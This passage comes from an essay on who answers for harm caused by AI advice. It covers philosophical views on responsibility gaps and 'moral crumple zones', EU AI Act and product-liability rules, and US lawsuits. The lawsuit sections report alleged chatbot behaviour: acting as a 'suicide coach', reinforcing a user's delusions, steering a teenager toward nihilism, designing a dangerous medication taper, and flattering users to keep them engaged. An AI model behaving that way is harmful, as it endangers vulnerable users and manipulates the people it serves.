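Responsibility is also hard to assign when many people each contribute a little to a harm. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this "problem of many hands" with Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiation machine that massively overdosed six patients in the 1980s and contributed to the deaths of three. The causes included software errors, inadequate testing, a bad interface, exaggerated claims about reliability and poor follow-up of accident reports. Any one of these failures might have been harmless without the others. Investigations of the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes in 2018 and 2019 found a similar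 mixture of design faults, human error, lack of training and problems in organisational culture.

When many people contribute to a harm, it can be hard to discover who should answer for it, but that doesn't mean nobody should. Everyone who worked on Therac-25 could have acted differently. In the ward example, an engineer could have documented the weighting, a purchasing manager could have asked about it, and the doctor could have telephoned a colleague.

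### Is there really a gap?

In *Responding to the (techno) Responsibility Gap(s)*, Friedman sorts those who replied to Matthias into those who doubt that the gap exists, those who accept it but see little reason for concern, and those who find it worrying. Tigard, one of the doubters, disagrees in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* both with pessimists who want to stop or scale back AI and with optimists who hope to bridge the gap, because both assume that technology has created one. He thinks that moral responsibility is flexible enough to cover new technology.

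Veluwenkamp and Hindriks (2024) give the most precise version of this reply in *Artificial agents*. They think philosophers are too quick to find responsibility gaps. Sometimes the harm was an accident, so the lack of anyone to blame is not a gap. In other cases, someone is indirectly to blame because of an earlier failure. A doctor at the bedside who cannot find out about the software's weighting may have a good excuse, but the hospital could have asked about it before buying the software.

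Veluwenkamp and Hindriks think people should worry instead about "control gaps", in which a machine or an organisation has power over what happens but lacks the moral control that should go with it. A control gap can be dangerous before anyone is harmed, so people have a duty to close it, for example through meaningful human control or better safety engineering. This idea is more useful for the ward than a gap in blame. If doctors accept every name on the screen, the hospital has a control gap even with a doctor on duty.

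Peter Königs accepts that responsibility gaps may occur but thinks people need not worry too much about them. Danaher, in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, goes further and argues that some gaps are welcome. In a tragic choice, every option sacrifices something important, and whoever makes it may carry the burden for years. Handing the choice to a machine could relieve people of that burden.

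There is something humane in wanting to spare a doctor the choice of who gets the last intensive-care bed, but an artificial moral adviser does not spare her, because she still has to give the order. The software does not make the choice impersonal either, because someone decided how much a year of life should count. Hiding that decision protects whoever made it more than it protects the doctor.

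### Delegating and taking responsibility

Porter (2021) argues in *Moral responsibility for unforeseen harms caused by autonomous systems* that people can be responsible for a system they no longer control if they decided to delegate to it. In one of her examples, a care home manager introduces robots that adapt to each elderly resident and help them stand up. One day a resident expresses his wishes in an unusual way while a noisy lawnmower runs outside, and the robot wrenches his shoulders and wrists. Nobody foresaw this, and nobody seems to have been careless.

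Porter attributes such a harm both to the person who delegates on the spot and to the people who designed, constrained and approved the system for that purpose. Others may therefore judge all of them morally for it, but they are not automatically to blame. They are to blame if they were negligent, or if the purpose of using the system did not justify the risk it imposed. So David might have to defend using the robots by showing that their benefits to residents and staff were worth the danger to someone like Tom.

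The term "delegation" fits the hospital better than the doctor, because the hospital decided to have software compare its patients. The doctor formally kept the decision, and if the hospital required her to consult the ranking, she may never have chosen to delegate anything. But a doctor who could ignore the ranking and always accepts it has delegated the decision in practice, even if it is formally still hers.

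In *AI and Responsibility*, Kiener argues that AI creates too much responsibility rather than too little. He starts from Bernard Williams's example of a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. It would be callous of the driver to tell the parents that the accident had nothing to do with him. Kiener concludes that someone is answerable for a harm if they caused it and had an obligation to guard against harm of that kind, even if they did everything they should have done.

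He then imagines a self-driving car that crashes in fog. Carol designed the software, which mistakes a brief gap in the fog for a clear road and speeds up. Dan, the owner, has fitted fuel-efficient tyres that grip less well on wet surfaces. Neither the software nor the tyres would have caused the crash alone. Carol and Dan both have to answer to the victims, and so does everyone else who contributed to the crash and had a duty to help prevent it. A small contribution may weaken the obligation to answer, but does not remove it.

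Kiener makes an exception for a backup that never takes effect, because it causes nothing. This is awkward for advisers. If the doctor had chosen the first patient before she looked at the screen, the company would apparently owe the family no answer for the death, even though its weighting would have led to the same result. The company would still have to answer to the hospital and the public for selling the software.

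Kiener (2025) also discusses how people might take responsibility that they would not otherwise have. Other philosophers had proposed that a military commander should accept blame in advance for anything her autonomous weapons do. Kiener objects that blame requires fault, so accepting blame cannot make an innocent commander blameworthy, and a guilty one is blameworthy already. But he thinks she can make herself answerable simply by saying so, even after the harm has occurred, much as people give permission.

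A hospital could apply this idea by naming a senior clinician who promises to explain to any patient's family how the software influenced a decision. The second patient's family would then know whom to ask, but unless the clinician had studied the weighting, she could tell them no more than the doctor could. Such a promise would also partly remedy the abundance of responsibility that Kiener describes, in which ten people owe the family an answer and each refers them to the next.

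### Does an adviser create a gap or a scapegoat?

Matthias considered having a human expert check what the machine does and take responsibility for it, but rejected this for software that diagnoses lung cancer in remote areas, because it is meant for places that have no expert. An adviser always has a human decision-maker, but this does not guarantee that someone can fairly be held responsible. Matthias pointed out that people cannot properly supervise a machine that has information they lack or works too fast for them. A doctor who cannot see the adviser's weighting lacks such information, so she can be blamed for the decision without having the control that would make the blame fair.

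The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls someone in this position a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash and protects the people inside. In an automated system, the nearest human may take the blame for a failure she could do little to prevent, and so protect the technology and the company behind it.

A Therac-25 operator could easily have become a crumple zone. She testified that she had grown used to the machine's many cryptic error messages, most of which had nothing to do with patient safety. She tended to ignore them, so she failed to notice when the machine was about to give an overdose. People who see harmless warnings all day usually stop reading them, so her mistake looks careless only when considered on its own. The designers could have foreseen this problem better than she could.

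Having more people check does not always help. In 1988 the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner carrying 290 people, having mistaken it for a military aircraft. Two nearby warships had identified the plane correctly, but neither challenged the Vincennes, because their captains believed that its sophisticated Aegis defence system gave its crew information they did not have. A junior doctor who thinks the ranking is wrong may reason the same way, and she would be harder to excuse than one who never doubted it.

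Experiments do not settle whether the public treats the human as a crumple zone, absorbing blame for an AI's failures. People held someone more responsible when her teammate was an AI, but they judged a selfish choice more leniently when an AI had recommended it.

An adviser can also create a responsibility gap and a crumple zone at the same time. If everyone blames the doctor for the effects of the hidden weighting, blame seems fully assigned, so nobody looks for the people who could have disclosed it. If the weighting had been an innocent oversight that nobody could have discovered, it might be that no one was responsible, and blaming the doctor would hide that.

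### Whom an adviser acts for

Even a fully documented adviser must be built with some attitude to risk, and its developer, deployer and users may want different ones. Thoma (2022), in *Risk Imposition by Artificial Agents*, calls the underlying question the "moral proxy problem". A system that cannot be responsible for itself acts on behalf of some human, but it may be unclear whether that is the individual user or whoever sets its choices across all users, such as a designer or a regulator. Thoma writes about machines that make decisions, but much the same question arises for machines that recommend them.

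In Thoma's main example, a rescue centre can send its only team to one of two accidents. Option A will certainly save one person. Option B has an even chance of saving three people or nobody. The expected number of lives saved is 1 for A and 0.5 × 3 = 1.5 for B. Designers normally build systems to maximise the expected value of a given objective, so a system that counts every life equally would choose B. Thoma thinks that many people would choose A after careful thought, and that this is neither irrational nor immoral.

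The choice looks different to someone who has to settle many such cases at once:

| | One case | 1,000 independent cases |
|---|---|---|
| Always choose A | Saves one person | Saves 1,000 people |
| Always choose B | Saves three people or nobody | Saves about 1,500 people, and almost certainly between 1,350 and 1,650 |

Thoma puts the chance that B saves fewer people than A at less than 0.5% with only 100 cases, and negligible with 1,000. A designer who chose A every time out of caution would almost certainly let hundreds more people die.

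This result holds only if the difference between the options is reasonably large. If B had only a 34% chance of saving three people, it would still save more people on average, 1,020 in 1,000 cases. But there would be about a one in three chance that it saved fewer people than A over those 1,000 cases.

The cases must also be independent, but users of the same adviser share its mistakes. Suppose the adviser always estimates B's chance of success at 50% when it is really 30%. B would then save about 900 people in 1,000 cases, and the more cases there were, the more certain it would be that B did worse. The statistical argument for B therefore gives developers a strong reason to check the adviser's estimates against actual outcomes.

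Even if the estimates are right, B saves nobody in about 500 of the 1,000 cases. In one of those cases, a cautious coordinator who would have chosen A by herself might follow the adviser's recommendation and send the team to B. The team then saves nobody, and the person it would have saved at A dies.

Whoever chose the adviser's attitude to risk should answer to the family of a person who was not rescued, because they adopted a policy that they knew would fail about half the time. They can reasonably reply that nobody could know in advance which cases would go badly, and that someone who did not know which accident she would be in would have had a better chance of rescue under this policy. That reply may not console the family.

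The coordinator's responsibility depends on what the adviser told her. If it gave her the odds for both options, she could have acted on her own caution, so she shares responsibility for taking the gamble. If it gave her only the location of the second accident, it made a choice that she did not know existed. Thoma considers it unfair to hold users responsible for a hard choice they would not have endorsed from their own point of view. She thinks it equally unfair to blame designers for the extra deaths if they built a cautious system to suit its users.

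Thoma sees a problem with the popular view that designers and users share responsibility. Anyone who must answer for a decision has some claim to have the system treat it from their point of view, but a system cannot follow both the designers' and the user's points of view when they conflict. An adviser can partly avoid the conflict by showing both options and leaving the choice to the user. If it cannot find out how cautious the user is, its designers might adopt the most cautious attitude that is still reasonable, a principle Thoma finds attractive.

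The strongest reason to let users decide is that reasonable people disagree about risk, and companies and governments should not impose one view on everybody. This argument works best when users bear the risk themselves, but in the rescue case the accident victims bear it. It is hard to see why their chances of survival should depend on the attitude to risk of whoever is on duty, or why a rescue service should accept about 500 more deaths in 1,000 cases so that its coordinators can follow their own attitudes.

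Developers of general chatbots already take the wider view in some respects. In its constitution, Anthropic asks Claude to imagine everyone who might plausibly send a particular message and to consider which response would be best overall. This is sensible for a question that might come from a nurse or a poisoner, but more doubtful for the man and his father, because the reply that does the most good on average may be bad advice for the man.

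### Managers who outsource moral decisions

Managers are often in between, because they have to accept the developer's decisions but make policy for their own staff. Uszkai, Voinea and Gibea (2021), in *Responsibility Attribution Problems in Companies*, argue that managers should not outsource moral decisions to artificial moral advisers or use them to offload responsibility for business decisions. Their main reason is that these advisers are not responsible for what they decide or do. They think companies still need ethics officers and consultants, and that AI should be a "moral enabler" that supports human judgement.

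Managers cannot transfer their responsibility to software, but they may sometimes be right to follow its advice. They rightly trust a spreadsheet to add up figures, though it is not responsible for anything either. Moral decisions are different because the people they affect may reasonably ask for reasons, and somebody has to believe those reasons and be able to defend them. A manager who understands an adviser's reasoning and agrees with it can do this.

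A human consultant can refuse, resign or give evidence to an inquiry, and software offers none of these protections. But consultants are not a complete safeguard, because a company can hire one to approve a decision it has already made and then blame her if it goes wrong.

The hospital's managers may have outsourced a moral decision without realising it. They probably thought they were buying a medical tool, but the software applied an ethical view without anyone having to ask it an ethical question. Managers cannot follow advice against outsourcing moral decisions if they cannot recognise such a decision in a purchasing contract.

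### Who answers for the last bed

Thoughtful people disagree about which patient had the stronger claim, and only one could have the bed. So perhaps nobody is to blame for the second patient's death. The clearer wrong is that a contested moral view influenced who got the bed, and nobody at the hospital had chosen that view or could explain it to the family.

If the company kept the weighting from its customers, it is the most to blame. It knew the software relied on more than medical facts, and it could easily have told the hospital. Favouring years of life was not a fault in itself. If the company documented the weighting but nobody at the hospital read the document, the hospital is more to blame.

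Whoever is to blame, the hospital owes the family the main explanation. It brought the software onto the ward, and it has duties to its patients that the company does not. A competent buyer would have asked how the software compares patients. If the company had refused to say, the hospital should have refused to buy. The hospital also decided how much time and training its doctors had and whether overriding the software would count against them.

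The doctor should tell the family that she followed a recommendation and how much she knew about it. The software is not responsible for anything. The doctor is to blame if she had time to ask for reasons and did not, though less than an organisation that had months to ask. If she had only ninety seconds, she is probably not to blame.

Not all the philosophers would accept this division. Matthias could hold the company's engineers responsible for a weighting they had fixed, but he would probably excuse them if the software had learned it from old cases. That seems too generous, because the company or the hospital could have tested the software before anyone used it. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks's point about indirect blame applies to anyone who should have tested it.

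Porter would be stricter and blame the company and the hospital even if they had been careful, unless the purpose of the software justified the risk to patients. Faster or more consistent decisions might justify that risk, but the hospital would have to show that the software produced them. Kiener would say the engineers, the managers and the doctor all owe the family an answer, whether or not they did anything wrong. He could still accept that the family should go to the hospital first.

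Thoma's problem raises the deepest disagreement, over whose weighting the software should have used. Someone planning for thousands of patients has a reason to maximise years of life, while a doctor treating individual patients may feel that she owes the bed to whoever is in more immediate danger. A doctor who follows the hospital's policy against her own view should not take the blame for it if the hospital is entitled to set that policy. But if the decision belongs to the doctor, the hospital should not have bought software with a weighting already built in.

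The case for a hospital policy seems stronger, because a patient's chances should not depend on which doctor is on duty. But the hospital would have to adopt the weighting openly and let doctors depart from it when a patient's circumstances justify it.

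## Legal liability for advice given by AI

If the second patient's family sued, a judge would have to decide whether someone had broken a legal duty or supplied a defective product, and whether this had caused a kind of harm that the law compensates. The judge would not have to decide whether years of life matter more than urgency. Courts have answered few of these liability questions about AI advice so far.

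### An airline's chatbot

The clearest ruling concerns bereavement fares for two flights. In November 2022, after his grandmother died, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about these fares. It replied that customers who had already travelled could apply for the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The chatbot also linked to a page with the airline's actual policy, which did not allow applications after travel, and Air Canada refused him a refund.

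In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims case before British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, the airline argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. It did not explain why. The tribunal took this to mean that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions", and rejected the argument because the chatbot was part of the airline's website. Moffatt had paid C$1,630.36 instead of the C$979.48 owed, so the tribunal awarded the difference of C$650.88, plus interest and fees.

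The decision rules out, at least for that tribunal, the defence that a chatbot is responsible for its own advice. It does not bind other courts or address the liability of the chatbot's developer.

Moffatt won by proving negligent misrepresentation, which has five elements. The company must owe the customer a duty of care, its statement must be untrue, inaccurate or misleading, and it must have been negligent in making it. The customer must also have reasonably relied on the statement and lost something as a result. Moral advice fits these elements badly. Suppose the chatbot had said that a good grandchild would fly home whatever the cost. No policy document could show that this was untrue, and a judge might well think it unreasonable to rely on an airline's website for moral advice. The tribunal saw no reason why a customer should check one part of a website against another, but it would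 be harder to excuse a man from questioning a chatbot's advice about what he owes his father.

### The EU's ban on manipulation

The AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, aims to prevent harm rather than compensate people for it. Article 5 bans AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. The ban applies only if the technique leads someone to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and this causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. A separate ban covers systems that exploit people's age, disability, or social or economic situation.

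According to *Prohibited practices*, guidance from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, these bans have applied since 2 February 2025 and require a case-by-case assessment. A large company can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

The recommendations in Wolff's experiments would hardly qualify as manipulation, because participants could see what the text recommended and why. Flattery is a closer case. A developer may produce a flattering model unintentionally, but the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* explains that the ban applies even when nobody intended to manipulate. The requirement of significant harm is harder to meet. A suicide would plainly count, but a friendship lost because a flattered user refused to apologise probably would not. The European Commission's guidelines on the ban are not binding, so courts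 will have to decide the cases in between.

### Human oversight of high-risk systems

The AI Act's strictest duties apply to "high-risk" systems, which fall into two groups. The first is AI that is, or is part of, a product that already needs an independent safety check under EU law, such as many medical devices. The second is AI for uses listed in Annex III of the Act, including recruitment, credit scoring and the triage of emergency patients. A listed system does not count as high-risk if it does not materially influence a decision, for example because it only tidies up work that a person has finished, but this exception does not cover systems that profile individuals.

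The software that ranked two patients for the last intensive-care bed would probably be high-risk, either as emergency triage or as a medical device. Classification depends mainly on the purpose intended by the provider (the Act's word for the developer), so a general chatbot does not become high-risk just because someone asks it a moral question. Providers must make sure users know they are talking to an AI, but the experiments on AI advice suggest that knowing this does little to weaken the advice's influence.

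Article 14 requires providers of high-risk systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. The people in charge must be able to understand the system's capacities and limits, stay aware of the tendency to rely on it too much, interpret its output, and disregard or override it. Article 26 adds duties for deployers. A hospital would have to:

- use the system according to its instructions
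- assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and support them
- monitor how the system works and report serious problems
- keep the logs under its control for at least six months
- tell patients when it uses a system listed in Annex III to make decisions about them, or to help make them

These duties have much in common with meaningful human control and would be useful on the ward. A hospital that counted overrides against its doctors, for example, could hardly claim to have given them the authority to override. But the Act sets no minimum time for a doctor to think. A hospital could train its staff, appoint a competent overseer and provide an override button, and still leave the doctor only ninety seconds for two failing patients. It could then show from its records that it had arranged for oversight, but not that she had any control over that decision.

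These rules might also leave the weighting hidden. Providers must record what a high-risk system is designed to optimise and how much its different parameters matter, but this technical file is for the authorities. The instructions given to the hospital must help it interpret the output, though the rules do not expressly require them to set out a moral weighting. The hospital could reasonably argue, however, that nobody can interpret a ranking without knowing the moral weighting behind it.

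Article 86 makes deployers legally answerable for some decisions. If a deployer relies on a system listed in Annex III for a decision that significantly harms someone's health, safety or fundamental rights, that person can demand that the deployer explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The right belongs to the affected person, so it is unclear whether a dead patient's family could use it.

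The duties on high-risk systems do not apply yet. The EU had planned to apply most of them from August 2026, but an amendment that took effect that July postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses listed in Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Until then, the hospital's obligations come from other laws, such as those on medical devices, data protection and professional negligence. Even once the duties apply, a fine under the Act would not compensate the family.

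### When software counts as a defective product

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive is meant to compensate people harmed by defective products. According to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products*, it adapts the rules to products with digital features and applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. Older products stay under the 1985 rules. The new rules treat software, including AI systems, as a product and make its manufacturer liable for a defect even if the manufacturer was not careless.

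Under the European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), a claimant must prove that a product was defective, that she suffered damage, and that the defect caused the damage. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider, among other things, the product's foreseeable uses and how its ability to learn after sale affects its safety.

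This makes it harder for a manufacturer to use Matthias's argument about the lift that changed its own settings. According to the Directive's preamble, a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for the harm that behaviour causes. The manufacturer normally still has a defence if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time.

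Proving a defect in an AI system could be very difficult for an ordinary claimant, so the Directive helps in two ways. If she presents enough evidence to make her claim plausible, the court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence. The court must also presume that the product was defective in any of these circumstances:

- the company fails to disclose evidence as ordered
- the product broke mandatory safety rules meant to prevent the damage she suffered
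- an obvious malfunction during foreseeable use caused the damage

If the claimant has proved a defect and the damage is of a kind that such a defect typically causes, the court must presume that the defect caused it. In technically complex cases, where proof remains excessively difficult even after disclosure, she may need to show only that the defect or the causal link is likely. The company can try to rebut any of these presumptions.

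If the company then withheld the weighting, a court could presume that the software was defective, which would help the second patient's family. Disclosure might end their case, because they would have to show that favouring years of life made the software less safe than people are entitled to expect, even though the same weighting gave the first patient the bed. They would have a much stronger claim if the software had favoured patients with long medical records, because anyone would consider that an error.

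The Directive also covers only certain losses: death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to private property and the loss of personal data files. Discrimination, breaches of privacy and purely financial losses do not by themselves create liability under it. Nobody can use it to claim compensation for living by a value they would have rejected if they had noticed it.

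Advice raises a further problem because the preamble says that information is not a product. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice considered a newspaper column that mistakenly recommended leaving grated horseradish on painful joints for two to five hours rather than minutes. A reader followed the advice and suffered a toxic skin reaction. The Court held, under the old directive, that the bad advice did not make the newspaper a defective product. A chatbot's developer might argue that an answer is information too. A claimant could reply that a newspaper only carries its columnist's words, whereas a chatbot is made to generate answers. The claimant's argument seems better, but the Court has not ruled on it.

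### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive

The Product Liability Directive applies to manufacturers, importers and some sellers, so a hospital that only uses software falls outside it. In 2022 the European Commission proposed a second law, the AI Liability Directive, to help people bring fault-based claims, including against deployers. It would have let courts order disclosure of evidence about high-risk systems and, under certain conditions, presume that the defendant's fault had caused the AI's output. According to Lexis+, a legal information service, the Commission withdrew the proposal on 11 February 2025.

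The withdrawal leaves claims against hospitals, banks and employers under each member state's negligence rules, without common EU rules to help claimants prove what an AI system did. It also affects people whose losses the Product Liability Directive excludes, such as victims of discrimination.

Users of moral advisers lost less than this suggests, because the proposal's preamble excluded cases in which a person acts after considering information or advice from an AI. The Commission reasoned that such harm can be traced to a human act, so proving its cause is no harder than it would be without AI.

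This is doubtful, because the family could easily trace the second patient's death to the doctor's signature but would struggle to discover whether she had thought about the patients or just accepted a name on a screen. Under the Commission's reasoning, the doctor becomes the natural person to sue because she is the easiest to identify, so she may become a moral crumple zone.

### Lawsuits over suicides

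In the United States, the main test of developers' liability comes from lawsuits by families who say a chatbot contributed to a death. Megan Garcia sued the chatbot company Character Technologies, its founders and Google after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, died by suicide. *In early ruling, federal judge defines Character.AI chatbot as product, not speech* (2025) lists her claims as product liability, negligence, intentional infliction of emotional distress, unjust enrichment, wrongful death and violations of Florida's consumer law.

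In May 2025 the federal judge allowed most of these claims to proceed. At that stage a judge assumes that the allegations are true and considers only whether they would support a legal claim, so the ruling did not find that the chatbot had caused the death. The judge treated the app as a product for claims about defects in its design, but not for claims about the ideas it expressed. The National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026) reports that the court was not prepared to hold that the chatbot's output was protected speech, which stops short of ruling that it was not speech. In January 2026 the parties told the court that they had agreed to settle, so there was no verdict.

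Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in August 2025 after the suicide of their 16-year-old son, Adam. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) reported their allegation that ChatGPT became his "suicide coach" and isolated him from his family. They mainly claim that ChatGPT was defectively designed and that OpenAI failed to warn users of its dangers. They bring each claim under both strict liability, which does not require carelessness, and negligence. OpenAI denied responsibility, arguing that Adam had misused ChatGPT and that ChatGPT had urged him to seek help more than 100 times.

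In February 2026, San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re: Petition for Coordination* (2026) brought the Raines' case together with eleven others, over the Raines' objection. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) gives the plaintiffs' breakdown of eight of the cases. Five concern deaths, and in four of those the plaintiffs also accuse OpenAI of breaking California's criminal law against deliberately aiding or encouraging suicide.

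MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026) reports that in August 2026 the judge approved the plaintiffs' lead lawyers. Late in the year, KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths* described the families as still learning whether the law can hold OpenAI responsible. No trial has yet tested their allegations.

Much depends on whether ChatGPT is a product, because strict product liability does not apply to services. OpenAI has called it a "software based service". *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime* (Field, 2026) reports that OpenAI, in separate suits over a shooting at Florida State University, argued that ChatGPT cannot be considered a product and that chatbots are not liable for the criminal use of factual information. In November 2026 the company asked the court to dismiss the amended versions of those suits as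 well.

Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety* (2026), a guide for lawyers, describes how courts can avoid this all-or-nothing question. They can consider whether a particular feature, such as a warning, a default setting or a safeguard, works like the parts of ordinary products that the law already covers. The guide adds that even a company with a good defence may first have to hand over evidence about its design decisions, internal tests and risk assessments. A lawsuit could therefore reveal a hidden weighting even if the family lost.

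### When the user harms someone else

Setzer and Raine were themselves the users, whereas in the intensive-care case the doctor used the adviser and someone else died. The nearest real parallel is the case of Suzanne Adams, whose son, Stein-Erik Soelberg, killed her and then himself. Her estate alleges in one of the coordinated cases that ChatGPT reinforced his delusions, and his estate has sued separately in federal court.

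OpenAI argued that the second suit should not proceed alongside the first. According to Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*, Judge Richard Seeborg disagreed in April 2026. He reasoned that whether ChatGPT encouraged harm to others and so caused Adams's death is not necessarily the same question as whether it encouraged self-harm and so caused Soelberg's. The ruling was procedural, and he did not find OpenAI liable for either death.

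Developers can argue in such cases that the user's own decision was the real cause of the harm. That argument is stronger against the second patient's family than against Adams's estate. The doctor was not delusional, she had a professional duty to decide, and her employer had given her the power to refuse the recommendation. Her formal authority could help the developer in court, even if she had almost no time to use it.

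### Why bad moral advice is rarely a legal wrong

One lawsuit comes closer than the rest to a complaint about moral or philosophical guidance. According to LBCI's *Lebanese family sues OpenAI over death of 15-year-old Mathias Habib* (2026), Mathias began asking ChatGPT about Stoicism in January 2026, after he decided to read Marcus Aurelius. His family, which filed the suit in October 2026, alleges that over the next three months the chatbot steered him towards nihilism and reinforced troubling ideas about life and death. The family also alleges that he asked it directly about ending his life, and that OpenAI alerted neither them nor the authorities in the 23 days before he died.

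If the Californian courts follow the distinction in Garcia's case, the family may do better with the complaint about safeguards than with the one about philosophy. A system that fails to respond when a child mentions suicide arguably has a design defect, whereas a conversation that makes nihilism attractive consists of ideas, and some library books also make nihilism attractive. The family could answer that a book does not adapt its argument to one reader for three months. That is a real difference, but a court would still need some way to tell harmful persuasion from philosophy.

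Courts have a clearer standard for judging medical advice than moral advice. In a 2026 suit over the death of a woman with epilepsy, her parents allege that ChatGPT designed a schedule for reducing the medication that kept her alive. Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* reports their claim that ChatGPT was effectively practising medicine without a licence. In such a case, doctors can testify about what a competent doctor would have advised. Moral advisers have no licence, and no profession sets a standard for them.

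The same is largely true of human advisers. In 1988 the Supreme Court of California ruled on a suit by the parents of Kenneth Nally, a young man who killed himself after counselling from the pastors of his church. The court held that counsellors who were not therapists had no legal duty to prevent a suicide. It reasoned in part that religious views differ so widely that a common standard of care would be impractical and possibly unconstitutional. A court might treat a company with hundreds of millions of users differently from a church, but it would face the same difficulty in setting a standard.

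There is a good reason to leave this gap in liability open. If people could claim compensation for bad moral advice, judges would have to decide which moral views are bad, and developers would have an incentive to make their systems give only the blandest answers. In the hospital case, a court would have to decide whether years of life or urgency should take priority, and it is no better placed to decide that than the doctor.

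Courts can judge whether a company was honest without taking sides on the moral question. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) describes suits that eight state attorneys general filed in October 2026. The states mainly allege that OpenAI made unfounded claims about safety, but also dispute its claim that ChatGPT is generally "trustworthy and reliable". They cite some models' flattery as evidence that the company manipulated users to keep them engaged, and they include damage to critical thinking among the harms. The states' allegations have not yet gone to trial. If courts accept their theory, a company that sold its adviser as impartial while hiding a slant could be liable for the false description, even if reasonable people hold the moral view behind the slant.
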